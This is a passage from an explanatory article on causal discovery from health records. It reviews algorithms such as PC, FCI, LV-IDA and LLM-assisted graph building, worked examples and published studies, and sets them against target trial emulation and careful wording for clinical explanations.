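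When the analyses adjusted only for characteristics at the start of the trial, the algorithms' adjustment sets removed about 36% of the bias, much like earlier published analyses. Another study of the same trial suggests that almost any reasonable choice would have performed similarly, so matching the experts here is weak evidence that the algorithms choose well. In *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024) drew causal graphs by hand in several ways. When they adjusted only for starting characteristics, all their adjustment sets gave similar, biased estimates.

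Adjusting for patients' characteristics at the start of the trial can't account for what happens to them later. Someone who becomes seriously ill in the third year may stop taking the pills and then die, which makes stopping the pills look dangerous. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, therefore reanalysed the trial with inverse-probability weighting, which can adjust for changes in health during the trial.

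The choice of variables mattered more in this type of analysis. The algorithms' adjustment sets left more bias than the set chosen by the trial's original expert team. Among the hand-drawn graphs, Debertin and colleagues got the best result from one that started with prognostic factors, meaning variables that affect the risk of death. They recommend listing all such factors first when drawing a graph by hand.

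They also warn that adjusting for variables that affect only adherence may increase bias. Suppose adherence depends equally on general health, distance from the clinic and chance, and that only health affects survival. In a simple linear model where each influence has a variance of 1, adherence would appear to improve survival by 0.33 units, although its true effect is zero. Adjusting for distance would raise this false effect to 0.50, because it removes variation in adherence that is unrelated to survival and leaves health responsible for a larger share of the remaining variation.

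Gururaghavendran and Murray's rule could have brought in such variables, because it accepted possible causes of adherence as well as of death. Some of the extra bias may therefore have come from the rule rather than the graphs. The algorithms also used only characteristics from the start of the trial, which put them at a disadvantage when the analysis covered later changes. A specialist might have got better results from the algorithms. Gururaghavendran and Murray advise researchers who don't know these algorithms in detail to use them only with expert help.

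The opposite mistake, leaving out a real confounder, is also a risk because PC and FCI can easily delete real edges in small samples. In *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, Malinsky (2024) argues that when a graph is used to choose adjustment variables, too many edges are better than too few. Malinsky's method reverses the usual test and deletes an edge only if the data show that any association is weaker than a chosen threshold.

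For example, with a partial-correlation threshold of 0.1, one conditioning variable and a 5% error rate, even an observed correlation of zero would not be enough to delete the edge in a sample of 200 patients. With 2,000 patients, an observed correlation below about 0.06 would be enough. Requiring this evidence before deleting an edge protects against missing confounders, but a denser graph can also bring in more variables that affect only the treatment, so this approach would not necessarily have helped in the placebo test.

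### Whether background knowledge repairs a graph

In the placebo study, the time order of the variables was essential for making the graphs interpretable, as it prevented absurd results such as arrows into age or race. An algorithm cannot determine from the data alone that nothing in a trial can change a participant's age.

The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* describes how researchers can build existing knowledge into the algorithm or compare the finished graph with it. Using the same knowledge for both would be circular. If a researcher forbids arrows into age, the absence of those arrows from the graph is not evidence that the algorithm works.

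Correct background knowledge can also make a graph worse if the software handles it badly. Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery*, found this problem in three widely used packages for the PC algorithm: pcalg, causal-learn and Tetrad. It occurs when a researcher tells the program that two variables have no direct link.

Suppose diabetes causes kidney disease, which causes anaemia, and the researcher correctly rules out a direct link between diabetes and anaemia. The packages delete that edge at the start and skip the test for it, so they never record that diabetes and anaemia become independent only after conditioning on kidney disease. Two of them, pcalg and causal-learn, use an empty separating set instead. As a result, they treat kidney disease as a collider and draw an arrow from anaemia to kidney disease, which is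 backwards.

Tetrad doesn't make this mistake, but it can fail to mark a real collider for the same reason. In most of the settings that Schubert and colleagues tried, giving these packages more correct knowledge made their graphs less accurate. Schubert and colleagues' own version of PC runs the skipped tests at the end, and its accuracy consistently improved as it was given more knowledge. Like PC, it assumes there are no hidden common causes.

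Incorrect knowledge is harder to deal with. *From Guess2Graph* proposes using experts' guesses only to decide which statistical tests to run first. The tests still determine the graph, so a bad guess can't override the data by itself.

### Language models as a source of arrows

Asking experts about every pair of variables takes a long time. Eleven variables have 110 possible arrows, and 50 have 2,450. A language model can answer the same questions quickly, and it can use the names and descriptions of the variables, which PC and GES do not use.

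*Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a system called LLM-CR. The language model GPT-4o first writes general rules for a dataset, for example that clinical measurements can't cause demographic characteristics. It then judges each possible arrow ten times, and the system accepts a verdict only if at least seven answers agree. After a further check against the rules, the accepted arrows form one graph, and GES builds another from the data.

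LLM-CR keeps every arrow that appears in both graphs. It gives each disputed arrow a score that combines its fit to the data, any nonlinear dependence it explains and the language model's confidence. Finally, it reconsiders missing arrows that the language model strongly favoured.

The table shows F1 scores on five datasets with reference graphs. The random-guess column uses the formula given earlier.

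| Dataset | Variables | Arrows | Random guess | PC | GES | GPT-4o with descriptions | LLM-CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | 5 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.978 |
| Milk filtration | 6 | 10 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.588 | 0.718 | 0.871 |
| Walking | 8 | 16 | 0.286 | 0.224 | 0.786 | 0.257 | 0.683 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 9 | 17 | 0.236 | 0.089 | 0.335 | 0.673 | 0.881 |
| Cerebral palsy | 11 | 30 | 0.273 | 0.183 | 0.502 | 0.539 | 0.805 |

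PC scored below random guessing on three of the five datasets. This comparison is a little unfair to PC, because PC often leaves edges without a direction and the random guesses are given the correct number of arrows. NOTEARS, which always gives directions, scored below random guessing on all five.

LLM-CR had the best score on four datasets. On the walking data, GPT-4o did slightly worse than chance, and combining it with GES gave a worse graph than GES alone. Other language models gave inconsistent results. With variable descriptions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.733 on the Alzheimer's data, but Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, scored 0.091. Without a reference graph, a hospital couldn't tell which model's graph was more accurate.

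Batool and colleagues also tested LLM-CR on data from 4,630 patients in MIMIC-IV, which has no reference graph. They checked whether the variables it linked to lung cancer could predict which patients had the disease. The AUROC was 0.784, compared with 0.645 for the next-best method. They acknowledge that this tests prediction, not whether the arrows are causal.

### Repeating published beliefs

A language model could score well because its training data included the answers. To check this, Batool and colleagues gave each model the name of a dataset and the title of its paper, and asked it to list the variables. GPT-4o named all 11 variables in a well-known protein dataset, so the researchers left that dataset out of their main results. It named four of the 11 in the cerebral palsy data and at most one in each of the other datasets.

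This makes it less likely that GPT-4o had memorised the datasets, but a model can also learn a graph's arrows from the medical literature. Thousands of papers discuss the causes of Alzheimer's disease. If experts base a reference graph on those papers, a model trained on them can reproduce much of the graph without inferring anything from the patients' data. The Coma graph comes from a 1984 dissertation on a diagnostic program, so decades of later publications may repeat its contents. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better on such tests, but their training data are also likely to contain more of the literature.

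Repeating the literature is useful where medical knowledge is settled, and it may be all that a researcher wants from background knowledge. It is most dangerous where the literature is wrong. Shen and colleagues point out that diabetic patients with higher blood sugar have more strokes, but lowering blood sugar consistently failed to prevent strokes in trials. A language model trained on many reports of the association might draw an arrow from blood sugar to stroke. GES might draw the same arrow, because the association is also in the patients' records.

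LLM-CR would then keep the arrow without scoring it, because both graphs contained it. But much of the medical literature consists of observational studies with the same kinds of confounding as health records, so the two sources can easily contain the same mistake. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a health record and a randomised trial. A fairer test of language models would use trials that reported results after the model's training ended, especially trials that overturned what doctors had believed.

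## What can a discovered graph add to a clinical explanation?

If its assumptions hold, a discovered graph can make some distinctions between the causes of an outcome, its effects, and signs that merely accompany it, which a list of a model's important features doesn't do. It can also sometimes give a range for the size of an effect. These results are useful for deciding what to investigate next. For a decision about a particular treatment, researchers usually do better to study that treatment directly, using a graph drawn by experts.

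### The argument for discovery

The case for adding discovered graphs to clinical explanations runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors act on explanations, so explanations should identify causes.
2. Trials can't test every causal relation that matters.
3. The graphs that experts draw are incomplete.
4. A discovered graph implies independences that anyone can test.
5. Explanations should therefore include discovered graphs.

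The first premise is true, but it also makes a false arrow more dangerous, because a doctor may act on it.

In their diabetes study, Shen and colleagues present discovery as an alternative to trials. In *Heterogeneous Causal Discovery of Repeated Undesirable Health Outcomes*, Adhikari, Muscioni and colleagues (2025) add that health care has so many interacting variables that it is difficult to design experiments to test every plausible mechanism. But a lack of trials doesn't make health records more informative. Robins and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee its accuracy at a known sample size, and their proof holds whether or not a trial is possible.

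An algorithm may find a link between recorded variables that experts overlooked. But it can't add a variable that nobody recorded, such as frailty, which experts can at least include in their graph. In the placebo test, the experts' choice of variables left less bias than the algorithms' choices.

The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because a graph drawn by hand also implies independences. A discovery program picks its graph to fit the independences in the data, so checking the graph against the same data proves little. Data from another hospital give a better test, but they can't distinguish between graphs in the same Markov equivalence class. In the earlier example where vasopressor doses cancelled the effect of severity, the wrong graph would pass this test at every hospital where doctors adjusted the dose in the same way.

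The argument therefore supports treating a discovered graph only as a source of hypotheses. An explanation can include these hypotheses if it labels them as such.

### Sorting a model's features

We can see what a graph adds by extending the invented population from the PC example, in which diabetes and hypertension cause kidney disease, which causes anaemia. Suppose 10% of people with anaemia receive a blood transfusion within a year, compared with 1% of everyone else. Kidney disease also raises blood phosphate, so 30% of people with kidney disease have high phosphate, compared with 1% of everyone else. Nothing else affects phosphate or transfusions.

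A developer ranks five features by how well each one alone predicts a transfusion. With perfect tests, FCI would give the graph in the fourth column.

| Feature | Transfused, with feature | Transfused, without | Part of FCI's graph | Causal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 10.0% | 1.0% | Anaemia → transfusion | Possible direct cause |
| Kidney disease | 4.6% | 1.9% | Kidney disease → anaemia | Indirect cause |
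| High phosphate | 4.1% | 2.2% | High phosphate ← kidney disease | Associate only |
| Diabetes | 2.7% | 2.1% | Diabetes o→ kidney disease | Undetermined |
| Hypertension | 2.4% | 2.1% | Hypertension o→ kidney disease | Undetermined |

High phosphate ranks above diabetes. Yet lowering phosphate would prevent no transfusions in this population, and preventing diabetes would prevent some.

The graph's edge marks determine how each feature is classified. A feature is a cause if full arrows lead from it to the outcome, and only an associate if every path from it to the outcome contains an arrowhead pointing back towards it. In the remaining cases, the graph does not determine which it is. Anaemia is a "possible" direct cause because an arrow in a partial ancestral graph can represent a route through other variables. If a doctor told the program that diabetes causes kidney disease, it would reclassify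 diabetes as an indirect cause.

The graph can also show causes that a model-faithful explanation leaves out. As in the earlier example of exercise and cholesterol, a model that has the anaemia entry could give kidney disease a score of zero, even though treating kidney disease early would prevent transfusions.

### Length of stay after heart surgery

*Causal determinants of postoperative length of stay in cardiac surgery* (2023) applied this kind of sorting to the records of 2,610 patients who had a coronary bypass or an aortic valve replacement between 2011 and 2016. These patients stayed in hospital for an average of 219 hours after surgery, compared with about 168 hours nationally. The researchers ran FCI with some clinical background knowledge to obtain a partial ancestral graph, then estimated effect sizes with LV-IDA.

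Most of the variables that clinicians considered predictors of a long stay appeared as causes in the graph. Age, diabetes, haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells), total operating time and complications were direct causes, while gender, race and the operating surgeon were indirect causes. If the surgeon affects length of stay only through intermediate steps in the graph, a hospital could examine those steps to find out why some surgeons' patients stay longer.

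The largest estimated effects on length of stay were 315 extra hours for neurological complications, 209 for dialysis before surgery and 131 for infections. Removing the breathing tube in the operating room shortened the stay by an estimated 47 hours.

These estimates are hard to act on. Patients on dialysis need it, so a hospital wouldn't save 209 hours by stopping it. The figure probably reflects kidney failure and the problems that come with it. The breathing-tube estimate may be confounded by indication, because doctors are more likely to remove the tube early from patients who are doing well. If the records don't capture how well a patient was doing, part of the 47 hours is due to the patient's condition.

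The researchers also ran an ordinary linear regression. It estimated an effect of a different size for dialysis and an effect in the opposite direction for cross-clamp time, the period when surgeons clamp the aorta. This may be because a regression with many inputs holds a variable's consequences constant along with its causes. The choice of method therefore matters, but determining which method was right would require knowing the true effects.

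### How several graphs give a range of effects

LV-IDA extends an earlier method, IDA, which *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) explains. IDA starts from the equivalence class that PC finds. For each graph in the class, it estimates the effect of $X$ on $Y$ by linearly regressing $Y$ on $X$ and the direct causes of $X$ in that graph. If $Y$ is one of those causes, the effect is zero.

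Suppose we measure the severity of diabetes (D), kidney disease (K) and anaemia (A) on scales with a standard deviation of 1. The correlations are 0.5 between D and K, 0.4 between K and A, and 0.2 between D and A. The same three graphs fit as in the PC example without hypertension:

| Graph | Effect of D on A | Effect of K on A |
|---|---|---|
| D → K → A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| D ← K ← A | 0 | 0 |
| D ← K → A | 0 | 0.4 |

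The effect of kidney disease on anaemia is therefore either 0 or 0.4. Two of the three graphs give 0.4, but this doesn't make 0.4 twice as likely as 0, because nothing in the data favours one graph over another. If we know that diabetes comes first, only the top row remains.

IDA assumes there are no hidden common causes. *Estimating Causal Effects with Ancestral Graph Markov Models* (Malinsky and Spirtes, 2016) introduces LV-IDA, which drops this assumption. LV-IDA lists the graphs consistent with FCI's output, including those with hidden common causes. For each graph, it records zero if $X$ doesn't cause $Y$, a regression estimate if the measured variables are enough to remove the confounding, and "NA" if they aren't.

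One test compared IDA and LV-IDA on a simulated system with eight measured and four hidden variables, using unlimited data. The true effect of one variable on another was 0.894. IDA returned 1.345 and 1.481, so its range missed the true value. LV-IDA returned 0.894, 1.345, 1.707 and NA. The NA means that in at least one graph that fits the data, a hidden variable could account for any share of the association, so the other three values can't be treated as bounds on the effect. An explanation that left out the NA would make the result look much more certain than it is.

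Malinsky and Spirtes also simulated 100 systems of 15 variables, four or five of them hidden, with 1,000 records each. LV-IDA had a mean squared error of 0.022, compared with 0.056 for IDA. These scores are favorable to both methods because the researchers used the estimate in each set that was closest to the truth, and a hospital would not know which one that was. The researchers also excluded the pairs of variables for which LV-IDA returned NA.

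Even without an NA, the range is not a confidence interval. It reflects uncertainty about which graph in the class is true, but not sampling error in each regression or mistakes in the class itself. *Data-Driven Causal Effect Estimation Based on Graphical Causal Modelling* (2022), a survey, notes that LV-IDA's performance depends on the accuracy of the learned graph. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) derives bounds directly from a partial ancestral graph, which avoids listing every possibility but still requires the graph to be correct.

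### Causal strength and feature importance in heart failure

Some researchers have tried to connect discovered graphs with prediction models. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (Hou, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the features a model relies on most are also the strongest causes. It uses 33 clinical variables from 7,333 patients in All of Us, an American research programme. Heart failure was present in 4,799 patients, and the rest had no cardiovascular disease.

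Hou and colleagues ranked the variables by their importance in a gradient-boosted tree model, a common and accurate type of predictor. They also ran a neural-network version of NOTEARS, which labelled 12 variables as causes of heart failure and 11 as effects. The importance ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the strength of the causes and 0.90 with the strength of the effects. As they acknowledge, high importance therefore did not indicate whether a variable was a cause or an effect.

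However, the directions of the graph's arrows are doubtful. The researchers also ran DirectLiNGAM, which made age the strongest *effect* of heart failure, whereas the nonlinear method made it the strongest cause. They took this as evidence that the nonlinear method is better. But a single constraint from background knowledge would have ruled out arrows into age, and getting age right is little evidence that the other directions are correct. Of the 22 variables that both methods placed, they gave opposite directions for nine, including glucose and creatinine.

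The way the study defined its outcome is a deeper problem. The discovery methods needed a continuous variable, so Hou and colleagues replaced the diagnosis with a score between 0 and 1 that a neural network calculated from the same 33 variables. They also removed the patients whom the network had misclassified. The variables determine this score, so none of them can be an effect of it, yet the graph shows 11 as effects. The study checked its results only against general medical knowledge. It provides decent evidence that importance rankings don't reveal the direction of causation, but little evidence that the directions in its graph are correct.

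### A graph learned inside a prediction model

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, built the graph into the predictor. Their model, cDEEP, predicts six outcomes in intensive care up to 24 hours ahead, including acute kidney injury, sepsis and death. Unlike Chain-of-Influence, it learns a separate number for each possible link, which is the probability that the network uses one variable when predicting another variable or an outcome. Training penalises high probabilities, so links that don't help the prediction tend to disappear. Depending on the outcome, 17 to 27 variables remained as "direct causes".

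The word "cause" here comes from Granger causality. Cheng and colleagues define a variable as a cause of an outcome if changing its value in the input can change the network's prediction, which is the model claim. Their "controlled direct effect" is the difference between the network's predictions with the patient's real value and with an altered one, whereas in causal inference the term refers to a change in what happens to the patient.

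Among the selected variables, creatinine appears as a direct cause of acute kidney injury, but doctors use creatinine to diagnose that condition. The pressure setting on a ventilator appears as a cause of delirium, but doctors choose higher settings for patients with sicker lungs. Cheng and colleagues cite literature supporting both links. They also suggest tracing a pathway back to find something a doctor could change, although they leave medical interventions to a future version of the model.

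The tests of prediction were thorough and used records from 187,427 patients. The model had an AUROC of 0.915 for kidney injury. When trained on patients aged 75 or younger and tested on older ones, it matched or beat, in most comparisons, other methods designed for new populations. A split by admission date gave similar results.

Cheng and colleagues argue that causes should predict more reliably than other variables when the population changes, and they cite a theorem that supports this if the graph is correct. But a version of cDEEP with access to all the variables did even better on the older patients. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst possible change in population, but it does mean that good predictions for older patients aren't evidence that cDEEP had found the causes.

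### Repeat emergency visits in insurance claims

Adhikari and colleagues did more to check the arrows in their causal graph. They analysed 461,754 insurance claims from 11,893 people with diabetes who had visited an emergency department, 45% of whom returned within 12 months. They used three algorithms to search for causes of a return visit among 335 features, nearly all of them diagnosis codes. All three algorithms assume there are no hidden common causes.

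Four clinicians then reviewed 30 of the links that one algorithm had found. A majority backed 17 and disagreed with 10, and the clinicians split evenly on the other three. Agreement among the clinicians was only fair (0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The other two algorithms supported links about 70% of the time when the clinicians had accepted them, and about 37% of the time when the clinicians had judged them non-existent. Agreement between algorithms may therefore help to rank hypotheses. In a second dataset of 3,020 emergency patients from Stanford, the same method found no causes of return visits.

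The most practical finding was that general check-ups and immunisations seemed to prevent return visits, and most of the clinicians agreed. But the study counted diagnosis codes only up to the second visit for patients who returned, and over the full 12 months for the others. Suppose everyone has a 5% chance of a check-up each month and check-ups have no effect on return visits. Someone who returns after three months has a 14% chance of having had a check-up since the first visit, compared with 46% for someone who doesn't return, so check-ups would look strongly protective. Short-sightedness also appeared among the codes that seemed to prevent return visits, which suggests that the results had a bias of this kind.

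Adhikari and colleagues present their method as a way to complement rigorous causal inference, not replace it. The clinicians' approval of the check-up arrow supports that caution, because they judged only whether the arrow was plausible, not how the data had produced it.

### Asking about one treatment

The main alternative is to start with one treatment question. Researchers describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, then imitate it as closely as possible with existing records. This is called target trial emulation. *A survey of using EHR as real-world evidence* (2025) credits the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues with introducing the idea for large databases. Applied to the breathing tube, it might look like this:

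| Part of the protocol | Ideal trial | Imitation with records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults stable enough at the end of bypass surgery for either option | The same, judged only from entries made by then |
| Options | Remove the tube in the operating room, or later in intensive care | The same |
| Assignment | Random | Doctors chose, so analysts adjust for their likely reasons |
| Start of follow-up | End of surgery | The same |
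| Outcome | Days alive and at home in the next 30 days | The same |

Experts draw a causal graph to decide what to adjust for, such as age, lung disease, heart function and bleeding. Writing the protocol also exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in a large graph. For example, length of stay is a poor outcome because a patient who dies early has a short stay. Setting a fixed start of follow-up would have revealed the unequal periods in the insurance study.

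The protocol can't supply missing information. According to the survey, researchers can't imitate random assignment if the database lacks the confounders. *Information Set Emulation* (2026) proposes using AI to recover some of them from clinicians' notes and other raw entries. Each recovered feature would need a record of where it came from, whether doctors had the information when they chose the treatment, and what causal role it plays in the planned trial. This could help when a surgeon noticed that a patient looked weak, but only if the surgeon wrote it down.

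| | Causal discovery | Target trial emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which variables might affect which others? | How would one treatment, compared with another, change this outcome? |
| Main assumptions | Causal faithfulness, suitable tests or scores and, for many methods, no hidden common causes | The records contain the common causes of treatment and outcome, and eligible patients could have had either treatment |
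| Typical signs of error | Impossible or unstable arrows | A result that conflicts with a trial, or an "effect" on something the treatment can't affect |
| Errors that are easy to miss | A plausible arrow in the wrong direction | Plausible bias from an unrecorded reason for treatment |

Emulation doesn't require causal faithfulness, so effects that cancel each other out are less of a problem. Its assumptions concern one treatment and one outcome, so specialists can examine them in detail, which nobody could do for every missing edge in a graph of 50 variables.

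Discovery is a sensible first step when researchers have many candidate causes and can test the best ones. Early users of IDA were in this position in genetics, where they chose among more than 4,000 variables for experiments that switch off genes. Discovery can also find dependences that an expert's graph fails to explain, or reveal faults in the records, as the arrow from death to radiotherapy did in the breast cancer data. Researchers who then estimate an effect should use data from different patients, because the usual confidence interval tends to be too narrow when the same data are used to select the graph and estimate the effect.

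### Wording for each level of evidence

The verb in an explanation can show how much evidence supports the claim. These examples use the invented population, and the last two refer to imagined studies of iron treatment for anaemia.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Association in the records | "Patients with anaemia receive transfusions more often." |
| Test of the model's inputs | "Without the anaemia entry, the model's estimate would be lower." |
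| Discovered graph, direction open | "Diabetes may contribute to kidney disease, or the two may share a cause." |
| Discovered graph, direction settled | "Anaemia is a candidate cause, if the graph's assumptions hold." |
| Range of effects | "The estimates run from 0 to 0.4 across the graphs that fit." With an NA, add: "Hidden causes could put the true effect outside this range." |
| Target trial emulation | "We estimate that iron prevents some transfusions, if we have adjusted for the reasons doctors gave it." |
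| Randomised trial | "Iron reduced transfusions in a trial of similar patients." |

Take a patient with kidney disease, high phosphate and anaemia, for whom the model predicts a 10% risk of transfusion. An explanation in the style of an influence chain might read:

> Kidney disease → high phosphate → anaemia → 10% risk of transfusion.

A doctor could reasonably conclude from this that lowering the phosphate would help. An explanation that kept to the evidence would read:

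> The model estimates a 10% risk of transfusion within a year, mainly because the record includes anaemia. Without that entry, the estimate would be 1%. In a graph learned from the same records, anaemia is a candidate cause of transfusion, and kidney disease is a candidate cause of anaemia. High phosphate appears only as a sign of kidney disease. We have not tested whether treating any of these would change this patient's risk.
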